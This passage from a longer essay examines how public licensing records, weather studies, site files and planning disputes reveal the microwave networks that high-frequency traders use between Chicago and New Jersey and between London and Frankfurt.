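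Knowing which firm made each trade would still not reveal its route. The estimated latencies of all fifteen licensed routes lie between 4.2 and 5.2 ms, a range no wider than the one-millisecond resolution of the CME's timestamps. A delay of 4.85 ms, for example, shows up partly at a lag of 4 ms and mostly at 5 ms. Outsiders also don't know how long each firm's computers take to react, and a faster reaction can make up for a slower route. Several firms may also share one route. The trading data could therefore confirm that someone was using links about as fast as those on the license map, but not which of the fifteen were working.

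### Rain as a test

Heavy rain and snow interrupt microwave links but not buried fiber. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, used this difference to study how fast links affect markets. They found that in 2011 and 2012, shares in New Jersey reacted to Chicago futures 2 ms later when it rained or snowed. Traders falling back from microwave to fiber would have caused about this delay. In slides for a Bank of Canada workshop, Shkilko and Sokolov (2017) gave one-way times of 4.5 ms for microwave and 6.5 ms for the Spread Networks cable.

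I think the weather pattern is the best evidence in either study that traders were using radio. Prediction programs, clock errors and exchange upgrades can all look like a faster link, but it is hard to see why their effects would vary with the weather.

In a 2016 draft of the paper, Shkilko and Sokolov added up readings taken every 15 minutes from 83 weather stations along the corridor. They used the total because a link fails if a single hop fails, so a narrow band of heavy rain is enough. Their main test compares intervals in which the total was at least one standard deviation above average with all others. About 10.5 percent of intervals met that threshold, and a typical episode lasted 49 minutes. According to the draft, the switch to fiber is automatic, although some traders may stop trading instead. Shkilko and Sokolov measured outcomes in 100 heavily traded funds and adjusted for market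 volatility at the time.

When the radio links failed, trading became slightly cheaper for everyone else. In the published version, adverse selection fell by up to 6.7 percent and trading costs by up to 5.2 percent. Adverse selection is the market makers' loss on out-of-date quotes, as in the SPY example. They charge for this risk by quoting worse prices, and the risk is smaller when nobody has a 2 ms lead. In money the effect is tiny. The draft reports a fall of 0.047 standard deviations in its measure of adverse selection, which had a standard deviation of 0.9 cents and a mean of 0.6 cents per share:

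$$0.047 \times 0.9 = 0.042 \text{ cents}, \qquad \frac{0.042}{0.6} \approx 7\%$$

Bad weather could also affect trading by making people gloomy or slow. To test this, Shkilko and Sokolov looked at periods with heavy rain in Ohio, which all the microwave routes cross but where few financial firms are based, and almost no rain at either end of the corridor. The effect was still present. Rain over Colorado, Utah and Wyoming, far from the towers, had no effect. The result also held in the afternoon alone, when morning fog is no longer a factor. Trading costs in the Chicago futures did not change, which makes sense if the links mainly carried news from Chicago to New Jersey.

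The test could not tell the routes apart. They run close together for most of the way, so a storm in Ohio can disrupt all of them. In eastern Pennsylvania they split into a southern branch toward Carteret and a northern one toward Mahwah. Analysts might in principle use local storms there to tell the two branches apart, but the study did not try this.

### When a working link has no visible effect on costs

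Around the start of 2013, Quincy Data, a company connected with McKay Brothers, began selling Chicago prices sent by microwave to any subscriber. Other providers soon followed. In 2013 and 2014, rain no longer had any measurable effect on trading costs, although the links were still running and more firms had access to their data. Shkilko and Sokolov attribute the earlier effect to unequal access. When all the fast traders lose the same advantage at once, market makers gain little. An observer relying on trading costs alone could have concluded that the links had shut down.

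The cost results are also more controversial than the delay. In a 2016 reply for the Modern Markets Initiative, a lobby group for high-frequency traders, Harts accepted the data but argued that they supported the industry, because wide access to fast links had removed the differences that raised costs. Studies of another route, between Frankfurt and London, have had mixed results. In *Fast and furious*, Rzayev, Ibikunle and Steffen found that faster transmission made trading cheaper in 2017 and 2018, and they suggested that their result differs from the rain study's because many more firms had microwave access by then. The later published version, *The market quality implications of speed in cross-platform trading*, qualifies this, finding that fast traders raise costs when they react to new information and lower them when they respond to temporary imbalances between buyers and sellers. In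 *A tale of two cities*, Sagade, Scharnowski and colleagues compared German stocks with similar French ones when a new microwave network opened, and found that trading conditions got worse for the largest German companies and better for medium-sized ones.

If a new link can raise costs, lower them, or leave them unchanged, the delay is a much better sign that one exists. Rzayev and colleagues found that 49 percent of price-changing trades in London came within 3 ms of a similar trade in Frankfurt. Fiber took about 4.2 ms on that route and microwave about 2.3 ms, so unless most of those matches came from prediction or coincidence, radio must have carried the information.

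## The automated reconstruction of 2020

The 2012 table covers a single day. In 2020, Bhattacherjee and colleagues, including Laughlin, built a tool that reconstructs the licensed networks between Chicago and New Jersey for any chosen date. They put the code and maps online. Their paper explains each step, so readers can check where the method could miss a network.

### From the database to a route

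The procedure goes like this:

1. Search the FCC's database for every license within 10 km of the CME's data center in Aurora.
2. Keep the licenses with service code MG (the Microwave Industrial/Business Pool, for private business links) and station class FXO (fixed stations). This leaves 57 licensees.
3. Drop every licensee with fewer than 11 license filings. This leaves 29.
4. Download all the licenses of these 29 companies, including those far from Aurora.
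5. Choose a date, and keep the licenses that were in force on it.
6. Join the links: if two of a company's links have a tower in common, they connect there.
7. Add a straight piece of fiber between each data center and the towers near it, up to 50 km away.
8. Find the fastest path from Aurora to each New Jersey data center with Dijkstra's algorithm.

Dijkstra's algorithm is a standard method for finding the best path through a network. It starts in Aurora with a time of zero and gives each neighboring tower the time a signal needs to get there. It then repeatedly goes to the unvisited tower with the lowest time, calculates when a signal sent through that tower would reach each of its neighbors, and updates their times if the new ones are lower. When it reaches the data center in New Jersey, it has found the fastest path.

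The algorithm has to compare travel times, because the shortest path is not always the fastest. A signal takes 5.0 µs per kilometer in fiber and 3.3 µs in air. Suppose a radio route reaches a tower 4 km from the data center. Covering the remaining distance in fiber takes 20.0 µs. Continuing by radio for another 4 km to a tower 1 km from the data center, and using fiber from there, is 1 km longer but takes 18.3 µs (13.3 µs in air and 5.0 µs in fiber).

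### What the filters could lose

The 10 km search should not miss any network fast enough to win. A signal takes 1.67 µs longer to travel a kilometer by fiber than by radio, so a network whose first tower was 10 km from the exchange would lose about 17 µs, more than the gap between first and fifth place in 2020. But the search is stricter than the rule for fiber, which allows 50 km. If a company's westernmost tower was 30 km from Aurora, its fiber connection would be short enough, but the tool would never have listed the company, so in practice the 50 km allowance matters mainly in New Jersey.

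Filtering by service code and station class removes mobile radio, broadcasters and other irrelevant licenses. The filter applies only to the search for candidates, so a company needs just one ordinary private microwave license near Aurora to pass. It would miss a company that registered all its links in another category, such as common carrier.

The minimum of 11 filings is based on how far a single hop can reach. Ten towers make nine hops. Even with 50 km of fiber at each end, the shortest of the three routes would leave 1,074 km for the radios, or 119 km per hop. A hop of just 100 km needs towers almost 200 m high. The tool found no network with fewer than 22 towers, so the threshold looks generous.

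The filter is generous only if one company holds the whole route. If three companies shared 24 licenses equally, each would have eight, and the filter would drop all three. Even if each had more than 11, the search around Aurora would find only the company at the western end. The tool treats each licensee as a separate network, so it could not have reassembled the route that three licensees shared in 2012. Bhattacherjee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for companies whose links together form a route. Their maps contain some possible leads. New Line Networks, which had the fastest route, also held some links that connected to nothing else. These could belong to a route that continues under another name, serve a local customer, or be part of a route still under construction.

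Some radio links leave no usable record. A link could use unlicensed frequencies, but the authors think this is unlikely in such a crowded corridor, where it would have no protection from interference. A link could also operate under an area license. *Global Perspective on Low Latency* (Tyc, 2018), a set of slides from McKay Brothers, says the company had exclusive use of a 28 GHz band for its links between the New Jersey exchanges. The FCC licenses that band by area, so the license records list no individual towers to connect.

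The tool also counts a link as working from the day the FCC grants the license. The paper's justification is that towers are expensive and hard to get, and that a company has to settle on its towers before it files. This suggests that a licensee is serious, but it still has 18 months to build. Even the leading networks missed deadlines for filing construction notices. FCC notices from 2019 list two New Line licenses, WRAC903 and WQZR835, as lacking one, and an earlier FCC notice lists a Webline Holdings license for the same reason. The companies may have built the links and forgotten to file the form, but if they never built them, the tool would have shown the links as active for 18 months.

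### Nine networks on April 1, 2020

Of the 29 licensees, nine had a complete route from Aurora to Equinix NY4 in Secaucus:

| Licensee | One-way latency (ms) | Behind the leader (µs) | Towers | Alternate paths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Line Networks | 3.96171 | – | 25 | 54 |
| Pierce Broadband | 3.96209 | 0.38 | 29 | 7 |
| Jefferson Microwave | 3.96597 | 4.26 | 22 | 73 |
| Blueline Comm | 3.96940 | 7.69 | 29 | 0 |
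| Webline Holdings | 3.97157 | 9.86 | 27 | 85 |
| AQ2AT | 4.01101 | 49.30 | 29 | 0 |
| Wireless Internetwork | 4.12246 | 160.75 | 33 | 0 |
| GTT Americas | 4.24241 | 280.70 | 28 | 0 |
| SW Networks | 4.44530 | 483.59 | 74 | 0 |

These latencies include the radio path and the assumed fiber, but no delay at the towers. The last column measures redundancy, as explained below.

The minimum for this route is 3.955 ms, so New Line was within 7 µs of it. Even if its towers stood exactly on the geodesic, a total of 4 km of fiber at the two ends would use up the 7 µs.

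New Line also led to the other two data centers. To the New York Stock Exchange in Mahwah it was 8.1 µs ahead of Jefferson. To Nasdaq in Carteret, the first three (New Line, Webline and Jefferson) were within 1.0 µs of each other, at 3.92728 to 3.92828 ms. (The paper measures the geodesic to Carteret as 1,176 km, 3 km less than Laughlin and colleagues did in 2012, which is why these times are slightly below the minimum given earlier.)

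Three licensees appear in both the 2012 and the 2020 tables. SW Networks lost 500 µs to its detour in 2012 and about 490 µs in 2020, which suggests it hardly changed its route. Jefferson's loss fell from 30 to 11 µs, and Webline's from 47 to 17 µs. The two studies share an author and a database, so the agreement on SW Networks tests the software more than the licenses.

### How towers and cables could change the order

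The ranking depends on what happens at the towers. Jefferson's path was 4.26 µs slower than New Line's but used three fewer towers. If every tower adds the same delay $d$, Jefferson is faster when

$$3.96597\,\text{ms} + 22d < 3.96171\,\text{ms} + 25d \quad\Rightarrow\quad d > \frac{4.26\,\mu\text{s}}{3} = 1.42\,\mu\text{s}$$

If each tower added 1 µs of delay, New Line would be 1.26 µs faster than Jefferson. At 2 µs per tower, Jefferson would be 1.74 µs faster. Jefferson would overtake Pierce at an even smaller delay, about 0.55 µs per tower, because Pierce used seven more towers than Jefferson.

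An old target of McKay Brothers, the company behind Jefferson, gives a rough idea of the delay at each tower. According to A-Team Insight's *McKay Brothers Builds Out Low Latency Microwave Connectivity*, the company aimed in 2014 for less than 8.05 ms between Aurora and Secaucus. This must be for a round trip, since a one-way trip takes less time than that even over fiber. The target was therefore about 4.025 ms each way, or 59 µs more than the 2020 estimate for Jefferson. If 22 towers caused the whole difference, each added 2.7 µs. The real figure was probably lower, since McKay was still straightening the route, and radios may have improved by 2020. But a delay of 1.4 µs per tower is plausible, so we can't tell from the license files who was fastest.

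The assumed fiber is a similar problem. Real cables follow roads and property lines, and 76 m of extra fiber would have reversed the order of New Line and Pierce. In *Just how fast?*, MacKenzie (2019) draws on years of conversations with people in the business to report that the leading firms' dishes used to stand several hundred meters from the CME's data center, and that the cable in between added perhaps as much as a microsecond. After a company affiliated with Jump Trading bought a field beside the exchange, Jump's rivals also moved closer. By late 2018 there was a tower just over 100 m tall in the grounds of the data center, and the firms had apparently been promised cables of equal length from it. If so, the fiber at the western end no longer gave any of them an advantage, but nothing comparable is known about the eastern end.

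### Networks that appear, improve and vanish

License dates also show how the networks developed. The lowest latency from Aurora to Secaucus fell from 4.00 ms in 2013 to 3.962 ms in 2020. New Line received 55 licenses in 2015 and had a complete route by January 1, 2016, when it held 95 licenses. It kept adding towers, and by 2018 it had the shortest path. Pierce completed its route only shortly before April 2020, with far fewer licenses than the other leaders, which shows that the placement of towers matters more than their number. Because Pierce's route was so new, it is also the most likely to have been licensed but not yet on the air.

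National Tower Company collected licenses quickly in 2013, completed a route to Secaucus and shortened it over the next two years. Its license count hardly rose in 2014 only because it gave up some towers while acquiring better ones. In 2017 and 2018 it canceled 71 licenses, and the network disappeared.

The licenses give no reason for this, but the contact details suggest one. Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQRL791* covers a National Tower license from June 2013 and lists a contact e-mail address at teza.com, the domain of the Chicago trading firm Teza Technologies. The street address and telephone number also match those in Mergr's company profile, *Teza Technologies*. Other National Tower files are less revealing. License WQWH995, from August 2015, has an e-mail address at nationaltower.net. By the time National Tower canceled WQRL815 in August 2018, the file gave the postal address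 of a corporate services firm in Delaware, though it still listed the old Chicago fax number.

Teza was getting out of the business. *HFT firm Teza said to be eyeing prop trading retreat*, on Risk.net, reported rumors that it was reviewing the future of trading with its own money. On March 22, 2017, Quantlab (2017), another trading firm, announced that it had bought some of Teza's technology and was taking on about 20 people. National Tower canceled WQWH995 one week later. The timing is consistent with a link between the sale and the cancellation but doesn't prove one. If Teza stopped using the network when it sold those assets, the last licenses remained active for more than a year afterward.

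### Why a slower network might survive

Webline was 10 µs behind New Line to Secaucus and 117 µs behind to Mahwah, yet it stayed in business while National Tower disappeared. Bhattacherjee and colleagues suspected that customers valued its reliability. To compare the networks, they used a measure called alternate path availability: the share of links that a network can lose while its latency stays within 5 percent of the minimum. For Secaucus, the limit is

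$$1.05 \times 3.955 = 4.153\,\text{ms}$$

A simple chain of towers scores 0 percent because any broken link cuts it. On the route to Secaucus, Webline scored 85 percent and New Line 54 percent. Their scores were 92 and 58 percent on the route to Mahwah, and 80 and 30 percent on the route to Carteret.

The zeros in the table have more than one cause. GTT Americas and SW Networks were above the 4.153 ms limit even with every link working, so they would have scored zero however many spare links they had. The limit is also very loose for the fastest networks, because a backup path almost 200 µs slower than the minimum still counts, even though it would be slower than every rival in the top six.

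Webline's radio links were also less vulnerable to weather. Its median hop was 36 km, against 48.5 km for New Line, and shorter hops lose less signal in rain and are less affected when the atmosphere stops bending the beam. That change lowers $K$ from 4/3 to 1 in the tower-height formula, which raises the Earth's bulge by 6.5 m under a 36 km hop and by 12 m under a 48.5 km hop. More than 94 percent of the frequencies on Webline's fastest path were below 7 GHz. New Line mostly used 11 GHz, which rain weakens more, and kept some 6 GHz links on its alternate paths.

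This suggests that Webline could have been the faster network in bad weather, and the authors think some firms may have subscribed to both. They say this is partly speculation. License files don't record outages, and nobody has compared the two networks' performance on rainy days.

### Who was behind the names

The authors knew that several licensees were fronts. They write that license files and press reports contain hints about who was behind Jefferson, Pierce and Webline, but they kept to the names in the FCC's database because such hints did not exist for every network and were sometimes hard to verify. This avoids false accusations and treats all licensees alike, but it means the table lists nine names for fewer than nine operators.

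License records link Pierce, like Jefferson, to McKay Brothers. Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WSMA370*, for Pierce, lists the same office address in Oakland, California, telephone number and e-mail address as Jefferson's WQOV564. The Pierce license dates only from March 2026, but a McKay Brothers address was already in the file for WQTP774, a license for a hop in New Jersey that Jefferson canceled in June 2017.

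This could affect the ranking. If the two companies' towers form one network, its fastest path can't be slower than Pierce's alone, which was 0.38 µs behind New Line. A signal could also switch between the routes wherever they share a tower, and shortening the path by 115 m would have put McKay first. Pierce's low score for alternate paths would matter less, since McKay could fall back on Jefferson's links. The authors leave joint analysis of licensees with the same owner to future work.

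New Line Networks is a joint venture of Jump Trading and Virtu Financial, two large HFT firms, according to BloombergQuint's *The Gazillion-Dollar Standoff Over Two High-Frequency Trading Towers*. The contact e-mail address in its license file, WQXF336, is at wcwtech.com. The first three letters match the initials of World Class Wireless, one of the fifteen licensees of 2012, which Amsterdam Trader's *HFT in my backyard* identifies as Jump Trading. An analyst who knew of World Class Wireless could have guessed from the e-mail address that Jump was involved.

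Webline's license files alone don't show who owns it. WRCL929, which covers a site labeled "CME", lists an office in Connecticut and an e-mail address at Webline's own domain. In 2019, Data Center Knowledge reported that three companies had licenses for the new tower at the data center: Jefferson, New Line and Webline. BloombergQuint described nearby antennas that belonged to New Line, McKay Brothers and the Chicago trading firm DRW. If the same three competitors are behind both lists, Webline belongs to DRW. This inference is reasonable, but no license file confirms it.

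Among the other names, AQ2AT's WQTQ666 has a contact address at Anova, which sells network connections, and SW Networks' WQOH571 has one at Scientel, a telecommunications firm. Blueline's WQWP480 leads only to another little-known name, Standard Backhaul Communications. Wireless Internetwork's WQQY382 lists a New York address but no trading firm.

Even a link's confirmed owner may not be its user. The trading firm IMC bought a stake in McKay Brothers. In Quincy Data's *High-Speed Trader IMC Buys Stake in Ultrafast Microwave Network*, McKay's Stéphane Tyc says that IMC gets no speed advantage, no lower prices and no access to information about other clients. An outsider who traced Jefferson to McKay, and McKay to IMC, could easily misjudge whose orders depended on the link.

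### Nine licensed networks, three competitors

MacKenzie wrote in March 2019 that at least 17 microwave links had been built between Chicago and New Jersey since 2010, but that only three firms were still competing to be fastest. Thirteen months later, the license files showed nine complete networks. Sorting the networks by operator and speed explains most of the difference. New Line, Jefferson, Pierce and probably Webline belong to the three competitors. Four more networks were between 49 and 484 µs behind, so they were not competing for first place, but they could still beat fiber by about 2 ms.

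That leaves Blueline, which was third on the route to Mahwah, less than 8 µs behind New Line. Its route may have been incomplete in early 2019, or MacKenzie's contacts may not have considered it a serious rival. Running the tool for March 2019 could test the first explanation. MacKenzie also mentions a possible fourth competitor, a new network that Scientel seemed to be building. This was probably not the old SW Networks route, which was far too slow.

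The total of 17 is also hard to match. The two reconstructions and National Tower together list 22 names with complete licensed routes. Some of the 2012 routes may never have been finished, and some operators, such as Jump Trading, apparently used more than one name.

There is no complete list of trading networks to test the tool against, so nobody knows what share it found. It found the networks of all three firms in MacKenzie's account, assuming that Webline is DRW's. But these were the best-known networks in the corridor, so finding them is only weak evidence that the tool could find one nobody had heard of. The tool may also have included networks with few traders among their customers, such as SW Networks, which had 74 towers and a detour of almost 150 km.

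### Rivals with the same files

Competitors appear to have made similar maps for themselves. One of Tyc's slides is a map of all active licenses filed since 2018, with the prediction that by the end of 2019 the three best networks would be within 1 µs of each other. The 2020 reconstruction has exactly this gap on the route to Carteret, though not on the other two. Another slide counts the experimental licenses granted within 200 km of Aurora, 41 in total from 2009 on, and names 19 holders. Some, such as Caterpillar and Intel, probably had nothing to do with trading, so McKay seems to have searched by place first and looked at the names afterwards, as the academics did. (The slides are dated May 2018 but count licenses from 2019, so they are probably a year younger.)

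One of those names, Services Development Company, shows why the search by place is useful. The name means nothing to an outsider, but ARRL's *Experiments Look to Leverage Low-Latency HF to Shave Microseconds off Trade Times* reports that Virtu Financial took over one of the company's licenses. McKay's engineers knew the industry and could recognize a rival's tower on sight, but they still tracked the files, which suggests that they learned something from the records that they could not easily learn otherwise.

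Nobody seems to have published an updated map of the corridor. A GitHub topic page from November 2025 lists the 2020 tool but no successor. Individual licenses show that the networks have kept changing. SW Networks let one license expire in 2021 and canceled another, WQPC365, in March 2025. AQ2AT and New Line renewed licenses in 2024, and Blueline did so in December 2025. Pierce received a new license in March 2026 for hops from a site called KLV to Driftwood and Ridgeway. DRW says on its website that it operates low-latency networks in the Americas, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Checking whether any of the nine routes is still complete would take a new run of the tool on current files.

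## London to Frankfurt, mapped from incomplete public registers

The FCC's searchable records cover the whole route from Chicago to New Jersey, but Europe has no equivalent. A microwave link from London to Frankfurt crosses the UK, Belgium, Germany and often a corner of France, and each country's regulator decides what to publish.

Alexandre Laumonier, an anthropologist based in Belgium, mapped the rival networks on this route anyway. He began publishing the results in 2014 on his blog, Sniper in Mahwah, which later also covered shortwave stations near Chicago. The second part of his series *HFT in my backyard*, which Amsterdam Trader republished in September 2014, explains where he got much of his evidence.

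The eastern end of the route is Equinix FR2, the Frankfurt data center that housed Deutsche Börse and the futures exchange Eurex. The two destinations in England were Slough, west of London, and Basildon, east of London, where Euronext had its computers. Some firms extended their networks to Cornwall, where a transatlantic cable comes ashore, to send data on to Chicago.

Laumonier's first map showed dishes belonging to six companies. Themis Trading's *Hi Manoj!* (2014) lists his count of towers for each: 45 for Jump Trading, 22 for Vigilant Global, 18 for Optiver, 13 each for Latent Networks and McKay Brothers, and 7 for Flow Traders. These add up to 118, but there were fewer separate towers because rivals often shared them. The count is also a poor guide to speed, since Jump had twice as many towers as anyone else but Laumonier didn't think it was the fastest.

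### Site files and a list of tall towers

Laumonier complained of "a distinct lack of transparency" among Belgium's radio regulators, but he found files on individual antenna sites. They showed Jump with Optiver and Flow Traders at Flobecq, and with only Optiver at Hannut. In Liège, Jump had a tower to itself, but Vigilant and McKay were both within 1.07 km. The competitors all want to be near the same geodesic, so a search around one firm's tower is likely to find the others.

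Two files on the same site can also show a change. At Hannut, Jump added a third dish between February 2012 and February 2013. Laumonier suggests that this may have followed Jump's purchase of a tower at Houtem, near the Belgian coast, on December 18, 2012. That is possible, but only about two of the twelve months between the files fall after the sale. The earlier file shows that Jump was already at Hannut ten months before it owned Houtem, so it was probably planning or running a route with a different Channel crossing. Laumonier didn't know which one, though he mentions Dunkirk and Calais as possibilities.

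His second source was Wikipedia's list of the tallest structures in Belgium, to which he added the names of the trading firms with dishes on each. Long hops need tall towers, and a small country has few, so such a list is a reasonable set of candidates. It would miss a network that used many short hops.

Laumonier visited the third tower on the list, at Wavre near Brussels, and saw three large Jump dishes. Two pointed toward Hannut, but he couldn't tell whether the third pointed toward Flobecq or Oostvleteren. The sites form a line across Belgium from Houtem, probably through Flobecq, to Wavre, Hannut and Liège. The post doesn't name any towers between Liège and Frankfurt, a gap of more than 200 km, or roughly a third of the route.

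As in the United States, a license or a site file doesn't prove that a link is working. Laumonier wondered whether Jump, Optiver and Vigilant really used the paths he had found between Newhaven and the Isle of Wight. An anonymous reader commented that firms had reserved some hops that were clearly impossible, hoping that radios would improve. Another replied that some "impossible hops" were already possible. Both sound like people in the business, but there is no way to check whether they are.

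### What the auction showed

The US Army built the Houtem tower in the 1970s and handed it over to Belgium in 2006. Laumonier corrected Bloomberg, which had described it as a NATO tower. The Belgian finance ministry put it up for auction in 2012. Laumonier's account of the sale, in the nearby town of Veurne, comes from one person who was there.

Only eight people attended the auction, including the three running it. The others included representatives of Jump and of a large Belgian law firm, which was probably bidding for a competitor. Bidding started at €255,000, and the government would have been happy with €400,000. After half an hour the price was €700,000, and the auctioneer raised the increment from €5,000 to €10,000. He called two breaks, apparently baffled by the interest in a tower that needed about $1 million of repairs. After three and a half hours, Jump won with a bid of €5 million.

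The numbers are at least consistent. Raising the price from €700,000 to €5 million in steps of €10,000 takes 430 bids, or about one every 25 seconds for three hours.

Laumonier found nobody who understood why Jump had paid so much. But the price in an auction like this depends on the second-highest bidder, who must also have been willing to pay almost €5 million. So at least two parties thought the tower was worth about twelve times what the seller hoped for, which is useful evidence of a race for the route, even without knowing who the bidders were. One of the losers then approached Jump and asked, "Can't we arrange?" Laumonier first took this as a request to rent space for dishes, but later thought the loser may have wanted to share bandwidth.

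### How much the height was worth

The Houtem tower is 243 m tall and stands on flat land. Laumonier argues that its height gave Jump only a limited advantage, because a tower's reach grows with the square root of its height. With the usual bending of the beam, the horizon from a height of $h$ meters is about $4.12\sqrt{h}$ km away. This gives 64 km from the top of the Houtem tower and 45 km from a tower half as tall.

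The tower-height formula used for the Chicago routes gives a more specific answer. Jump's crossing was 87.8 km long and used frequencies of about 7.45 GHz. Over open water, ignoring ships, the beam at the midpoint must clear:

- Fresnel height: 8.7 × √(87.8/7.45) = 29.9 m
- Earth bulge: 87.8² ÷ (50 × 4/3) = 115.6 m

The sum is 145.5 m. When the two ends are at different heights, the height of the beam at the midpoint is their average. The English end was at Swingate, on the cliffs of Dover, where the ground is about 141 m above the sea. Even with a dish at ground level there, the one at Houtem would need a height of only

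$$2 \times 145.5 - 141 = 150\,\text{m}$$

On a normal day, Jump had more than 90 m to spare. If the atmosphere stops bending the beam and $K$ drops to 1, the bulge grows to 154 m and the required height to about 227 m, only slightly less than the tower provides. The extra height may therefore have improved reliability, though dishes partway up the Swingate towers would reduce the need for it. Competitors managed with less height, most of them by crossing from Dunkirk, which is closer to England, with dishes on a building called the Tour du Reuze.

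Laumonier also found public evidence, left by the tower's previous owner, that the crossing worked. A 1979 US Department of Commerce paper gave measurements of signal fading on a 5 GHz link across the Channel.

### Two visits' worth of dishes

A Bloomberg photograph from about early July 2014 showed two dishes at the top of the tower. When Laumonier visited in early September, there were three, so he concluded that Jump had added one in between. If Bloomberg's photograph was older than its story, the dish may have gone up earlier.

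The third dish fits the route he inferred. Jump's path split at Houtem, with one branch going through Swingate to Slough and the other through Ramsgate to Basildon. A tower that connects one inland neighbor with two places in England needs at least three dishes, so two would have been enough for only one branch, unless there were others lower down. But long hops over water sometimes use a pair of dishes at different heights to reduce fading, so the third dish may not point in a third direction.

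Laumonier also went inside, through doors a workman had left open. He photographed the equipment and found an emergency stop button that would have cut the link. He knew he was on private property and published hardly any of these pictures, so readers can't use them to check his account. He photographed the dishes from outside, and anyone with a good lens could do the same.

The visit to Wavre and press reports revealed a fire that no license file would record. Early on May 24, 2014, the day before elections in Belgium, arsonists set fire to the tower. The broadcaster that owned it put up a 50 m replacement for television, radio and mobile antennas, but this was too short for Jump, whose dishes stayed on the original tower. Laumonier was certain that all the cables had burned and that Jump's network had failed for some time. The tower had new cables by early September.

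An outage with a known date would be a good test of whether the link was carrying trading data. As with rain between Chicago and New Jersey, an analyst could check whether London prices reacted more slowly to price changes in Frankfurt after the fire. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the effect might be small because other networks were still running.

### Who else was on Jump's link

Laumonier reported that Jump shared its network with Perseus, a company that sells fast connections, and with a second data provider that he was "not at liberty to name". A license file doesn't change when the licensee sells part of the capacity, so even a complete and correctly attributed map would undercount the firms that depend on a link.

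He used a simple example to show what sharing means for speed. Suppose a link carries 100 megabits per second, and each message is a 64-byte packet that takes about 6 µs to send. Four customers react to the same news at nearly the same time:

| Customer | Packet ready (µs) | Wait (µs) | Fully sent (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 3.001 | 14.999 | 24 |

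Customer 4 reacted only 3 µs after customer 1, but its packet finished 18 µs later. Also, a customer limited to a 10-megabit share can send only one packet about every 60 µs.

Laumonier concluded that no customer of Perseus would ever be as fast as Jump. The example doesn't quite prove this, because it treats all four customers alike, and Jump, as the owner, would have to wait its turn too. To be faster, Jump would need priority or a reserved share of the capacity. It could presumably arrange either on its own equipment, but the post has no evidence of how Jump divided the link.

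The claim about Perseus has some support in the comments on the post. One reader mentions a joint "WCW/Jump/Perseus" network to Frankfurt (WCW is World Class Wireless, Jump's licensing name), and another guesses that the trading firm IMC used it. Both commenters are anonymous and may simply be repeating the post. The account of the bidding at Veurne is also weakly supported, because it relies on one attendee's memory. The evidence for the towers is stronger, because Laumonier linked to the site files and gave locations that others could visit.

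### Licenses for a mast that did not exist

The shortest path from London to Frankfurt leaves England near Richborough, in Kent, but the sea there is too wide for ordinary towers, so firms cross farther south. MacKenzie estimates that the detour adds around 10 µs, which corresponds to 3 km of extra path. This is a small part of the 2.3 ms journey, but it is 25 times the gap between the two leading Chicago networks in 2020. If only one firm could cross near Richborough, it would have a clear lead over competitors that still took the detour.

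Vigilant, which belongs to the Chicago trading firm DRW, wanted to build a 322 m mast there. New Line Networks, the US name of the joint venture between Jump and Virtu, also wanted to build a mast there. By the tower-height formula, two 322 m masts could be about 137 km apart over open water, more than twice the limit for 100 m towers.

Themis Trading's *The Case of the Small English Town vs The Large HFT Tower* (2016) reports that UK regulators granted Vigilant radio licenses for the Richborough area in 2015, although there was no mast to put the dishes on. The licenses were the first public sign of the plan to build one, months before Vigilant applied for planning permission in June 2016. But a tool that reconstructs networks automatically and counts every link as working from its license date would have shown a Channel crossing from a mast that nobody ever built.

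Vigilant held public meetings in late 2015. Laumonier published a transcript of one in the village of Ash, and Amsterdamtrader's *Lenterman joins Citadel* reproduces part of that transcript. One resident asked whether the mast would be used for high-frequency trading. Vigilant's representative replied that it would transfer data and that such trading made up perhaps 3 or 4 percent of the company's activities. Asked again, he said he would have to check with the traders. He confirmed that the network would link the UK with Belgium but said he wasn't sure whether it went on to Frankfurt.

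The resident then asked about specific towers. The representative denied that Vigilant already had a connection through Swingate, where Laumonier's 2014 post had placed its dishes, and declined to comment on Houtem. Laumonier guessed that the resident had either done a lot of research or found "some information on a blog". If the blog was Laumonier's, a local objector had used his map to choose the questions, and the answers then became new evidence.

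Vigilant soon disclosed the mast's purpose. In January 2016, *Plans for mast 'taller than The Shard' proposed for Richborough Power Station* (Chessum, 2016) quoted a spokesperson for Vigilant and DRW who said that the mast's uses would "include trading and investment activities in financial markets". The spokesperson also promised community radio, wireless broadband and education projects. At that stage, Vigilant had only asked Dover District Council whether it would need a full environmental assessment, and the council had said yes.

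In February 2016 Ash Parish Council voted unanimously against the mast. The decision belonged to the district council, where Vigilant hadn't yet applied, but Themis Trading reported that the vote denied Vigilant the right to build, and it expected an appeal.

### Why the council refused

The district council's planning committee considered both masts in January 2017. Vigilant wanted 322 m at the former Richborough power station, and New Line wanted 305 m at nearby Kings End Farm. (Press reports also give Vigilant's mast as 305, 320 and 324 m, but 322 m is the company's own figure.)

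Both applicants now openly described the masts as infrastructure for finance. Vigilant made what it called a legally enforceable commitment to let others use its mast, and promised a community fund of at least £2 million. New Line said it would welcome third parties on its mast and give some of its revenue to local groups.

The offers to share weakened the case for two masts. In a report quoted by KentOnline, the planning officer noted that each applicant considered its own mast able to carry the other's equipment, while national policy called for as few masts as possible. The officer also thought the masts would harm the landscape and the setting of historic buildings. According to The Independent's *High-speed traders' plan to build radio masts taller than Eiffel Tower*, he saw no benefit to the national economy and criticized Vigilant for not properly assessing the risk to wildlife, including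 water voles.

The committee rejected Vigilant's mast by nine votes with one abstention, and New Line's unanimously. KentOnline reports that the companies had chosen the area for its line of sight to a mast in Belgium, and that the National Grid had also objected to Vigilant's plan. In August, Vigilant (2017) said it would not appeal and would look for "less intrusive" ways to serve the financial sector.

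One objector, the countryside charity CPRE Kent, seems to have misunderstood what the masts were for, although it had filed detailed responses to both applications. Its *Giant phone masts rejected* (2017) calls them phone masts and urges mobile operators to share. The charity knew the sites, the heights and the bird species at risk, and it could oppose the masts effectively without knowing their use, as could most people who read a planning file. Identifying the trading link took someone who already knew about the towers across the Channel.

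Seven years later, in January 2024, Dover District Council approved a microwave tower at Guston Farm, on Richborough Road in Ash, under a simplified procedure for telecoms equipment. The online case summary gives the tower's coordinates but not its height or the applicant. The tower may have nothing to do with trading, but its location makes it an obvious place to start updating the map.

### What regulators publish today

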